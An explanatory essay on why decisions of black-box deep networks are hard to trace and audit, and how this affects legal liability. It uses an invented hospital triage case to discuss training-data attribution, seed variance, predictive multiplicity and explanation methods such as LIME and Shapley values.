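# Auditing and liability for black-box deep-learning decisions when they cannot be traced

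## What is a black-box model, and what would it mean to trace its decision?

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into an output through several layers of simple arithmetic units. Its designers run a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs fit a large collection of examples, rather than writing the rule that leads from input to output themselves. Banks use neural networks to read cheques, and hospitals have tried using them to predict disease. When such a model gives an answer that hurts someone, a court or an auditor (a person outside the team that built the system, who examines it against stated criteria) will want to know how the model produced that answer, and often nobody can tell them. A model is called a black box when people cannot read off the reasons for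 its outputs. This also makes it hard to say whether responsibility for the harm lies with the model, its data, the company that sold it or the institution that used it.

In an invented case, a hospital buys a triage classifier, a model that sorts arriving patients by urgency. The vendor developed the model itself and trained it on old patient records bought from a data supplier. A nurse types in a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and symptoms, and the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1. Patients who score below 0.5, a cut-off the vendor set and the hospital accepted, may go home. A man of 52 comes in with pain in his jaw and upper back. He scores 0.31, and the nurse sends him home. That night he has a heart attack that leaves him with lasting damage. A careful doctor would have kept him at the hospital. The hospital's log contains what the nurse typed and the score, but the vendor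 keeps the model's internals secret.

### From a written rule to a trained network

The hospital could have used a short written rule instead. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives a simple example, a rule for deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. Good weather counts for 6 points, a willing partner for 2, and a site near public transport for 2. The person goes if the total is above 5. Only the weather matters with those numbers, since the other two factors add up to 4. If the threshold is lowered to 3, the person also goes in the rain, provided that the partner is willing and the site is near public transport. If that rainy trip turns out badly, the decision to go can be traced to a total of 4 and a threshold that somebody set at 3.

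A unit in a neural network does the same sum. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias, which is the threshold with its sign reversed. Then it passes the total through a curve that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

With the festival weights and a threshold of 5, good weather alone gives $z = 6 - 5 = 1$ and an output of 0.73. A partner and a nearby station without good weather give $z = -1$ and an output of 0.27. (Most recent networks use a different curve but compute the sum the same way.) The smoothness matters for training because a tiny change in a weight now makes a tiny change in the output, whereas under the original rule the output would either stay the same or flip. It also requires people to decide how to interpret an output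 such as 0.73. Here, as in the triage classifier, people add the convention that 0.5 or above counts as a yes.

The textbook's network for reading a handwritten digit arranges these units in layers. Its input is the brightness of 784 pixels. Each of 15 units in a hidden layer ("hidden" means only that the layer is neither input nor output) computes its own weighted sum of all 784 values and passes the result to ten output units, one for each digit. The digit with the highest output is the answer. The network has 11,935 weights and biases, which together are its parameters. The mathematics site 3Blue1Brown describes a digit reader with two hidden layers of 16 units and 13,002 parameters. Both are small teaching examples. A review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) put a typical deep-learning system at hundreds of millions of weights, and the largest now have many billions.

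Nobody picks these numbers by hand. Training begins with arbitrary ones and with examples to which people have already attached the right answer, 60,000 images in the case of the digits. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. The textbook uses

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \lVert y(x) - a \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $y(x)$ is the correct output for image $x$, and $a$ is the output that the network actually gives. The procedure works out, for each weight, how much the cost would rise or fall if that weight were a hair larger; this set of slopes is the gradient. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. In practice it computes the gradient on a handful of examples, takes the step, picks up the next handful, and goes on until the average error stops falling. Suppose a 9 comes out as an 8. The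 next step does not install a rule about 9s. It shifts thousands of numbers slightly, so that the outputs for that image and for the others in its handful come out a little nearer to the mark. With ten images to a handful, a single pass through the collection makes 6,000 such steps.

After training, the developers test the network on a test set, which is data not used in training. For the digits, this is 10,000 images in the handwriting of 250 other people, and the textbook's program gets more than 96 percent of them right. Developers can't tell from this overall figure why the program gave any particular answer.

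The program that does all this is 74 lines long. A reader who knows some programming can follow each line but will find nothing about loops or vertical strokes, because whatever separates a 9 from an 8 is in the 11,935 parameters. Similarly, an expert with the triage classifier's source code would learn how the vendor trained the model, but not what makes a patient urgent.

Having the parameters as well would help less than one might hope. Anyone who has them can redo every multiplication and get the same 0.31, so in one sense the calculation is as open as the festival rule. But while the 6 in the festival rule represents a dislike of rain, nobody chose a meaning for the digit reader's 7,312th weight. LeCun and colleagues stress that engineers do not design the layers of features in a deep network. In image networks, the early layers typically respond to edges and the later ones to arrangements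 of edges and parts of objects, but researchers learned this by examining networks after training. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* imagines hidden units that each detect one piece of a 0, but warns that a trained network need not work that way.

*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes a field-wide divide between two traditions. In one, people design the symbols and the rules of inference, while in the other they design only the procedure that uses data to change the connection strengths. People working in the second tradition still choose the examples and labels, the cost function, the number of layers, when to stop training, and the cut-off.

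### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

The term "black box" covers three largely unrelated obstacles, which Jenna Burrell distinguished in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people, including most judges and nurses, cannot read code or statistics. The third, and Burrell's main interest, is complexity, where even an expert with full access cannot match what the model computes to any line of reasoning a person would follow.

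The distinction between secrecy, lack of training and complexity matters because they need different solutions. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of training. Neither does much about complexity, which the vendor's own engineers face too. In the triage case, secrecy is the obvious obstacle, but the complexity would remain even if the vendor opened its files.

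Yu and Spina Alì (2019), in *What's Inside the Black Box?*, an article on the use of AI in legal research, give a hospital example. A group at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a deep network called Deep Patient on the hospital's records. On new records it proved good at predicting a wide range of illnesses, liver cancer and schizophrenia among them, and by this account its developers had no idea how it did so. The people in the dark had built the thing and had the data, so neither secrecy nor lack of expertise can explain their position. (The article also describes deep-learning systems as reprogramming themselves, which is loose. The program stays as it was; the parameters move.)

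### What "tracing" can mean

Tracing a decision to inputs means finding which features of the case produced the output. For the man with jaw pain, his normal pulse may have lowered the score, or the absence of the words "chest pain" may have. Tracing a decision to training means finding which training examples or steps of the training procedure produced the output, such as a group of old records in which patients with jaw pain had only needed a dentist. Tracing a decision to design choices means finding which recorded human decisions about the model's goal, data, testing or use led to the output, such as the decision to set the cut-off at 0.5.

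One of these kinds of tracing can succeed when another fails. An expert could retype the man's record with "chest pain" in it, watch the score jump, and learn that the symptom field mattered, without knowing which old records had made it matter. If the supplier found that one batch of its records was faulty, and the vendor retrained the model without that batch and got a score of 0.7, they would have traced the error to training without learning which of the man's features had connected him to those records. And an old email in which the vendor decided not to test on patients without chest pain would be a trace to a design choice, even if tracing to inputs and tracing to training had both failed.

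Yu and Spina Alì recount two incidents that show why it matters what kind of trace is available. Hewlett-Packard's face-detection software failed to find Black people's faces because it looked for a difference in contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, a measure that worked badly on darker skin in certain light. People had chosen that measure, so the failure could be traced to a design choice. When Google's photo service labelled Black people as gorillas, Google could not at first repair the image-recognition model. Instead, it removed words for monkeys from the service's search engine, which treated the symptom without fixing the cause.

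According to the same article, hidden bias in a deep network is difficult to detect, and it is then difficult to tell whether the algorithm or the data is at fault. This matters for lawsuits because, in the triage case, the source of the bias determines whether to blame the vendor or the data supplier.

### What a claimant has to prove

How much a missing trace hurts an injured person's claim depends on who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side must prove a given fact and loses if it cannot. By default, the person claiming compensation bears it. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi et al., 2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the main routes to compensation and what the claimant must prove on each.

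In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant caused the damage by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must identify the standard of care, which is the level of precaution the law expects of a reasonable party in the defendant's position, and prove that the defendant fell below it. The duty covers only foreseeable risks. Under strict liability, someone who keeps a dangerous object or runs a risky activity for their own purposes is liable if it causes the harm that made it dangerous, even if they were careful.

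Product liability is a form of strict liability in which the claimant must prove that the product was defective, but not that the producer was careless. In the European Union, a product is defective if, when it went on the market, it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. American doctrine relies more on whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or limited a foreseeable risk. Whichever of these routes the claimant takes, they must also prove that the careless act, defect or dangerous activity caused the damage. If the man would have had the same heart attack, with the same damage, in a hospital bed, the classifier's error did not cause his injury.

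The law has shifted its focus before from people's conduct (negligence) to the condition of a thing (defect). Fernández Llorca and colleagues, following the legal scholar David Vladeck, note that people first sued over failed products by claiming negligence. Strict liability took hold as negligence became harder to prove, especially for complex products.

### The problem as stated in 2022

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, says that when a classifier has hidden layers or a great many parameters, the criteria behind its decisions often "cannot be traced to a particular point of model training". It concludes that nobody can fully account for or explain the predictions, that the models are therefore hard to audit, and that the law needs a new basis for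 deciding whether models, data, vendors or administrators are liable for the harm. The paper is mostly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but this passage concerns ordinary classifiers.

The conclusion is broader than the premise, which rules out only tracing a decision to the model's training. An expert might still be able to trace a decision to its inputs, and the white paper later grants that harms may in principle be traceable to design choices. Drawing on an argument from the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, it says the obstacle in that case is that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. It therefore proposes Reward Reports, in which designers record their choices before and during use.

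Of the candidates listed, the model and the data cannot be sued, even if they are faulty, because the law does not recognise an AI system as a person. The vendor and the administrators (in the triage case, the hospital) can pay, as can two parties that the passage leaves out, the developer and the data supplier. So the "new basis" must be something a court or an auditor can examine to judge both the system and the people behind it. They would naturally examine the reasons for the decision. Where nobody can produce those reasons, they could instead examine records of what people did and measurements of how well the system performs.

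The man's score of 0.31 came from training, which set every parameter used to compute it. The claim that the score cannot be traced to "a particular point" means that it came from so many small steps, nearly all of them taken to fit other patients' records, that no single step or record stands out as its source.

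## Why can a decision not be traced to a point in training?

The digit reader's training takes 6,000 small steps in one pass through its 60,000 images, and developers usually run many passes. Write $\theta_0$ for the arbitrary parameters at the start, $\theta_t$ for the parameters after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the gradient on the handful of examples that comes up next, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. After $T$ steps the parameters are

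$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\, g_0(\theta_0) - \eta\, g_1(\theta_1) - \dots - \eta\, g_{T-1}(\theta_{T-1})$$

The training updates add up to the finished model, but the decision to send the man with jaw pain home can't be traced to one of them, because each update depends on those before it. The gradient at step 5,000 depends on $\theta_{5000}$, which all the earlier steps helped produce. The update at that step reflects how a half-trained network responded to ten examples, and the same ten examples would have produced a different update earlier in the run.

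A model with one parameter, $y = wx$, is enough to show the problem. The training data are three points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Training starts at $w = 0$, takes the points one at a time, and for each one adds $0.05 \times x \times (y - wx)$ to $w$, which is the gradient step for squared error.

| Order of the points | Step from (1, 1) | Step from (2, 2) | Step from (3, 6) | $w$ after one pass |
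|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 6) | 0.050 | 0.190 | 0.792 | 1.032 |
| (3, 6), (2, 2), (1, 1) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.900 | 0.924 |

The point (2, 2) accounts for 0.190 in one order and 0.020 in the other, although the data are identical. Subtracting a point's contribution also doesn't give the result of training without that point. In the second run, subtracting the 0.900 that came from (3, 6) leaves 0.024, but running the pass again without (3, 6) gives 0.240, because the other two points start from a worse fit and produce larger steps.

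Here the output is $w$ times the input, so credit for $w$ is also credit for the output. In a deep network, the effect of one weight on the output depends on the weights in the other layers, and there is no natural way to divide a score of 0.31 into shares.

### Replaying the whole run

A vendor that logged the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the step sizes could still train the same model again, provided the hardware and software repeat their calculations exactly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes every random choice in training so that the same data always yield the same parameters. An algorithm called REPLAY saves occasional checkpoints instead of storing the model after every step, and re-runs training from the last checkpoint to reach the step of interest. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by imitating demonstrations, uses REPLAY in this way.

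With such a log, an investigator could find "a particular point" in training by running the man's record through every intermediate model and looking for the last step at which his score fell below 0.5, say from 0.502 to 0.499. But that step would explain very little, because it lowered the score by only 0.003. Earlier steps had brought the score to 0.502, and later ones lowered it to 0.31. The ten records used in that step might all concern something unrelated to his case, such as broken wrists.

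Fernández Llorca and colleagues define traceability as the capability to keep track of a system's processes, typically through documented records. A run that the vendor can replay fully meets that definition. But a claimant who asked why the hospital sent him home would get several thousand pages of correctly ordered arithmetic that don't explain the decision.

### Leaving an example out

It is more useful to ask what the model would have done without a given example. Most training-data attribution methods use this idea to estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. The direct way is to delete the example, retrain the model, and compare the outputs. Doing this for each of 60,000 examples would require 60,000 trainings, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) revived a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 80s.

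Let $R$ be the average error over $n$ training examples and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. At the minimum the slope of $R$ is zero. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. This tilts the surface by $\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, where $L(z, \theta)$ is the error on $z$ alone, and the minimum slides somewhere else. How far it slides depends on how sharply the surface curves, which is the information in the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of $R$. Setting the slope at the new minimum to zero, and keeping only first-order terms, gives

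$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example starts with weight $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. To turn a shift in the parameters into a shift in the error on the case at issue, multiply by the gradient of that error:

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

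A training example's influence on a test case can be estimated without retraining the model, by multiplying the test gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training example's gradient. The result is large when the training example and the test case both have large gradients for the same parameters, and the rest of the data only weakly constrain those parameters.

The three points from before show how good the shortcut is. Fitting $y = wx$ to them by least squares gives $w = 23/14 = 1.643$. Take the output at issue to be the prediction for $x = 1$, which is simply $w$, so that the test gradient is 1. Using half the squared error as $L$, the gradient of (3, 6) is $-3 \times (6 - 3 \times 1.643) = -3.214$, and the Hessian is $(1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3$. The estimated change is

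$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{3}{14} \times (-3.214) = -0.230$$

which puts $w$ at 1.413. But the remaining points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), lie exactly on the line $y = x$, and refitting to them gives 1.000. The shortcut has the direction right and covers a little over a third of the distance.

The error comes from the curvature. The point (3, 6) contributes 9 of the total of 14, and the estimate still includes that 9 after the point is removed. Dividing −3.214 by the remaining 5 gives the correct answer, −0.643. For the point (1, 1), which contributes only 1 of the 14, the estimate is 1.689 and the true value is 1.692. In this example, the shortcut is very accurate for a point that has little effect on the model but inaccurate for the one that has a large effect. A lawsuit is more likely to concern a point with a large effect.

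### Does the estimate hold in deep networks?

The derivation assumes that the error surface is bowl-shaped and that training reaches the bottom. Neither assumption holds for a deep network, because its error surface has many valleys and developers normally stop training before it reaches the bottom of one.

Koh and Liang tested whether a training example's influence on a decision can be estimated, using a network with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the standard handwritten-digit images. They took the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified image and removed them one at a time. After each removal, they retrained for 30,000 steps from the parameters already learned and compared the actual change in error with the estimate. The correlation was 0.86, a good result, though only for a tiny network and without retraining from scratch.

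Their hospital example is closer to the triage case. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 hospitals to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 3 readmissions among 4 children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the fault, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the "child" feature, but the influence estimates did. For one misclassified child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. This example shows tracing to training data at its best, but Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves, and their model was logistic regression, which has no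 hidden layers and has a bowl-shaped loss surface.

The four records out of 20,000 also show that responsibility for a decision can be concentrated in a few records. In another experiment, Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of a large image network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. For 335 of the 591 test pictures that the network had classified correctly, they could flip the answer by altering one training picture in a way no viewer would notice. The Berkeley white paper's claim that decisions cannot be traced to a point of training is therefore too strong as a universal rule, because one record sometimes does decide a case, though it is difficult to know when.

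Results for larger networks were less encouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining across several network designs. For the digit image with the highest error, they measured how well the estimated ranking of the 40 most influential training examples matched the real one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A network of 2,600 parameters scored 0.87, LeNet (44,000 parameters) 0.51, and ResNet-50, a standard image network with 25.5 million parameters, 0.22. On small colour photographs the decline was less regular. Greater width, like greater depth, reduced agreement. On a toy dataset of flower measurements, widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.56.

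On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The benchmark was itself unreliable here, because training the full model for two more passes, with nothing removed, lowered the error on one test image by 0.679. They note that such changes can mask the effect of removing a photograph. They doubted that leaving out one image in 1.2 million has a measurable effect, and suggested removing groups instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues reviewed such experiments, held that the cause of the fragility was still unclear, and examined the validation procedures themselves.

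### Attribution since 2025

Recent methods are much better, so the case against tracing should not rest on results from 2020. MAGIC does not assume that training reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface. It uses the chain rule to work backward through the actual sequence of updates and compute how the final output would respond to a slight change in the weight of each training example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by deleting random 1 percent subsets of the training data, retraining with all the random choices held fixed, and comparing predicted with actual errors. The correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image network, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they trained further on instructions, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

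They call the result the exact influence function, but MAGIC computes only the slope at full weight exactly. To predict a deletion, it still follows that slope in a straight line down to zero weight, as the older shortcut did. For a model trained to the minimum on the three points above, it would give 1.413 again. Deleting a random 1 percent of a large dataset is an easy test of this straight-line prediction, because no such subset is likely to supply most of the curvature. Deleting the few records that matter most would be a harder test.

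MAGIC also requires the vendor's training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights do not change the slope abruptly. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines are not smooth. Developers can often build a smooth counterpart, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports adapting training procedures this way and computing such gradients for models of up to two billion parameters. But if the triage vendor trained its classifier in the ordinary way and kept no log, an expert would have to train a smooth counterpart, and the findings would be about that counterpart.

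The remaining obstacle is that each prediction needs its own backward pass through the entire training run, which takes an amount of computation comparable to training the model once. That might be feasible for one injured patient, but not for an auditor with 10,000 decisions to examine. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce this computation. One pass can handle a weighted mixture of several predictions as easily as a single prediction, so they choose a small number of informative mixtures and use them to estimate the influence on each prediction. They report better results than existing alternatives with the same compute budget on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

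Retraining a large language model usually takes too much computation to serve as a check, so researchers plant facts in the training data and see whether a method can find them. *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a test that corrupts a fact in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. The test then removes the ten examples each method ranks highest for the affected entity, retrains the model, and counts how often it still gives the corrupted answer. Removing the examples picked by attribution methods lowered that rate more than removing those picked by simpler baselines.

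In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied one condition at a time and showed that attribution methods can miss most of the documents that taught a model a fact. They trained a language model of about four billion parameters on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents stating them. They then used each method to rank the training documents and measured the share of the correct ones that ranked at the top. With one document per fact, the share for TRAK, a well-known method, was about 90 percent. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it was under 10 percent. The share for EK-FAC, another leading method, fell from 70 percent to 45. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK's share dropped to nearly zero. Plain keyword matching did well throughout, helped by the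 distinctive names in the invented facts.

This matters for the triage case because old patient records are repetitive. If the classifier learned to discount jaw pain, it probably did so from hundreds of similar records, and repetition made these methods fail.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two correctable causes. First, the methods average over all the words in a document, though only a few state the fact. Second, the usual error measure gives almost no gradient for a word that the model already predicts with confidence. The gradient includes a factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the word, so the factor is only 0.01 for a word predicted at 99 percent. Removing that factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents from 1 percent to 100 for one simple method in one setting. On an outside benchmark,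 they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model, using eight random seeds. When they ranked the documents with TRAK, the largest removal lowered the retrained model's accuracy on the facts by 8 percent with the factor in place and by 40 percent without it, so the corrected ranking had found more influential documents. The main set of attribution runs took about 2,400 hours on high-end graphics processors. Yu and colleagues still advise caution in using existing methods in real settings, and name copyright protection as one of the high-stakes uses.

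An expert in 2026 could thus offer a court a list of suspect records, which on its own is a lead for further inquiry. If the vendor cooperates and someone pays for the computing, the expert could also offer a model retrained without those records to show what happens, and this can be strong evidence about them.

### The part that no data explain

All these methods look for the source of an output in the data. Some of it lies elsewhere. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and both usually depend on a seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. With another seed the same data give another model. Ilyas and Engstrom write the consequence as an equation. Let $f$ be the output of a model trained on given data with a fresh seed, and $\hat f$ any prediction of it from the data alone. Then

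$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over seeds. A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The second is the variation from seed to seed, which they call fundamentally unattributable to data. Fixing the seed, as MAGIC does, makes that term zero by holding the seed's contribution constant, and the contribution is still there in the output.

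Changing only the random seed used in training often makes very little difference on ordinary test data, which is why developers can miss its effects. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The paper compares models that differ only in something arbitrary, such as the seed. In practical systems from many domains, models that matched on the ordinary test behaved differently in stress tests on unusual or shifted inputs. Doing well on one stress test was often a poor guide to doing well on another. The paper concludes that arbitrary choices such as the seed determine "substantively important aspects of the decisions".

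In medical imaging, accuracy scores still vary from one random seed to the next. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates this variation, basing its size on earlier studies, to work out how much more evidence a developer needs before claiming that one model beats another. If two runs of the same model can differ by a statistically significant margin, a similar margin between a vendor's model and a rival's is weak evidence that either model is better.

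For a person affected by a decision, the most useful measurements come from work on predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that decide the same case differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 people described by two yes-or-no features, 25 for each combination. The right answer is "yes" if exactly one feature is present. No linear rule (a weighted sum with a threshold, like the one for the cheese festival) gets all four groups right. The four best rules each get 75 people right, so accuracy gives no reason to choose among them, but each fails a different group. For every one of the 100 people, one of the four rules gives the wrong answer and the other three give the right one.

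To measure this in real data, Marx and colleagues start from the most accurate linear model, $h_0$, and collect the set $S$ of all linear models whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. They define two quantities:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

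The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two models disagree about person $i$ and 0 when they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set would reverse the decision. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer replaced $h_0$ with one other model in the set.

They applied this to eight datasets on reoffending and missed court appearances in the United States. Two of these, on rearrest for any crime and rearrest for violent crime, came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The best linear model for predicting rearrest for any crime was wrong on 33.4 percent of test cases. When competing models were allowed one percentage point more training error, the discrepancy was 17 percent and the ambiguity 44 percent. One competing model matched the original's error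 to the decimal on both training and test data, but gave the opposite prediction for a particular person. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

Marx and colleagues found that ambiguity in predictions of violent rearrest differed by race, at 72.9 percent for African Americans and 37.2 percent for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the approach to models that output a probability, with data from medicine, lending and criminal justice. In its rearrest data, the ambiguity was 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanic people. African Americans had higher ambiguity than white people in the first study but lower in the second, so nobody should assume in advance which group is most affected. The figures also depend on the performance measure used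 to judge models "equally good".

Marx and colleagues arrived at the 44 percent by searching, person by person, for a competing model that disagreed, so it is not the share of decisions that retraining would flip. When they fitted 1,100 models with varied settings instead, they found an ambiguity of 10 percent. Their prediction problems were also hard, and a more accurate model leaves less room for conflict. They prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the original model's error rate plus the tolerance. For a triage classifier with 5 percent error and a one-point tolerance, the limit is 11 percent. All their models were linear, so the evidence for deep networks comes from the seed experiments, where the same kind of disagreement appeared without anyone searching for it.

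Suppose the vendor had trained the triage classifier ten times with the same records, settings and cut-off, changing only the seed. Suppose all ten versions were equally accurate on the test set, but seven gave the man with jaw pain a score below 0.5 and three gave him a score above it. The vendor's documentation would be identical for all ten except for the recorded seed. Nobody had a reason for choosing a particular seed, so an auditor cannot uncover one. The auditor could still ask why the vendor trained the model only once and never checked which patients' results depended on the seed.

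## How much can an auditor learn by testing, explaining or opening the model?

An auditor who arrives at the hospital after the man's heart attack might get a login to the classifier, a copy of its parameters, the vendor's old emails, or some combination. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the values of certain hidden units. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its parameters, and train it further. Outside-the-box access, which an auditor can have with or without the other kinds, covers code, documentation, training data, details of how the institution uses the system, and the developer's test results.

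In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) list what the owner of a system has and a challenger usually lacks: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. They argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so good documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests may partly make up for limited access to the model. However, an auditor cannot learn from queries alone who set the cut-off at 0.5 or whether anyone objected.

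### What queries can establish

If the auditor had a login, she would start by retyping the man's record from the hospital's log. If the vendor has not replaced the model since, she gets 0.31 again, which rules out a fault in the display or the log. She can change one field at a time and see how the score changes. She can also run the records of past patients whose illnesses are known and count the errors.

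But the auditor can't try every input. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms alone can be combined in 1,048,576 ways. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs are worth trying, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box tests are unreliable at finding failures that the usual test sets miss. An auditor who doesn't think to test jaw pain will probably miss the problem with it. Her tests can prove that the model fails on some inputs, but a clean result proves little about the inputs she left out. A developer who knows how an auditor will test or explain a model can also tune it to look better than it is.

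An auditor who can only query a product also can't tell which part of it produced a result. If the vendor had put a hand-written rule in front of the network to lower the score of anyone under 55, the auditor would see low scores for younger patients and might blame the network's training.

An auditor who has some data can use queries to detect the influence of a feature that the model never receives. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) starts with the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of the decision but used the zip code, which is a close substitute for race in a segregated city. Scrambling the race column would not reveal this influence, because the model ignores that column. The paper's method instead alters the other columns until they can no longer be used to predict race, runs the altered records through the unchanged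 model, and measures how much its accuracy falls.

For a numerical column and two groups, the method matches people by rank within their own group and gives each pair the midpoint of their two values. If the median income is 30,000 in one group and 50,000 in the other, both become 40,000. People keep their rank within their group, and the difference between the groups disappears. The auditor could use this to check whether a patient's sex affects triage scores through the way nurses record symptoms. She would need a file that includes sex and outcomes. Because the method treats one column at a time, it can miss influence from a combination of columns.

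### Three explanations of one score

Suppose the auditor varies only two fields of the man's record and gets these (invented) scores:

| | Normal pulse | Fast pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw and back pain only | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Chest pain as well | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. The man's case has two such explanations: he would have scored 0.80 with chest pain or 0.70 with a fast pulse, and either score would have kept him in hospital. Both are true, so a vendor required to supply only one can pick the one it prefers.

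Feature attribution instead divides the score among the fields. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), generates variations of the record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting the variations closest to the original most heavily. If the man's own record counts fully, a record with one change counts a quarter, and the record with both changes counts a sixteenth, the best-fitting sum assigns −0.43 to the absence of chest pain and −0.33 to the normal pulse. If one change counts a half and two changes a quarter, the values are −0.39 and −0.29, and nothing in the man's case determines which weighting of the records is right.

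Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation begins with a reference patient, here one with chest pain and a fast pulse, who scores 0.90. It switches in the man's own values one field at a time, notes the change at each switch, and averages over every order in which the switches could happen:

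$$\phi_{\text{pulse}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.80-0.90)+(0.31-0.70)\big] = -0.245$$

$$\phi_{\text{symptoms}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70-0.90)+(0.31-0.80)\big] = -0.345$$

The two add up to −0.59, exactly the gap between 0.90 and 0.31. (Twenty fields have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, so software approximates the average.)

If the reference patient instead has chest pain and a normal pulse, the man's pulse matches, so it gets zero and his symptoms get the whole −0.49. Whether his pulse "contributed" to the decision therefore depends on whom the expert compares him with. Software commonly averages over a sample of patients, which makes the choice of comparison harder to see but doesn't remove it.

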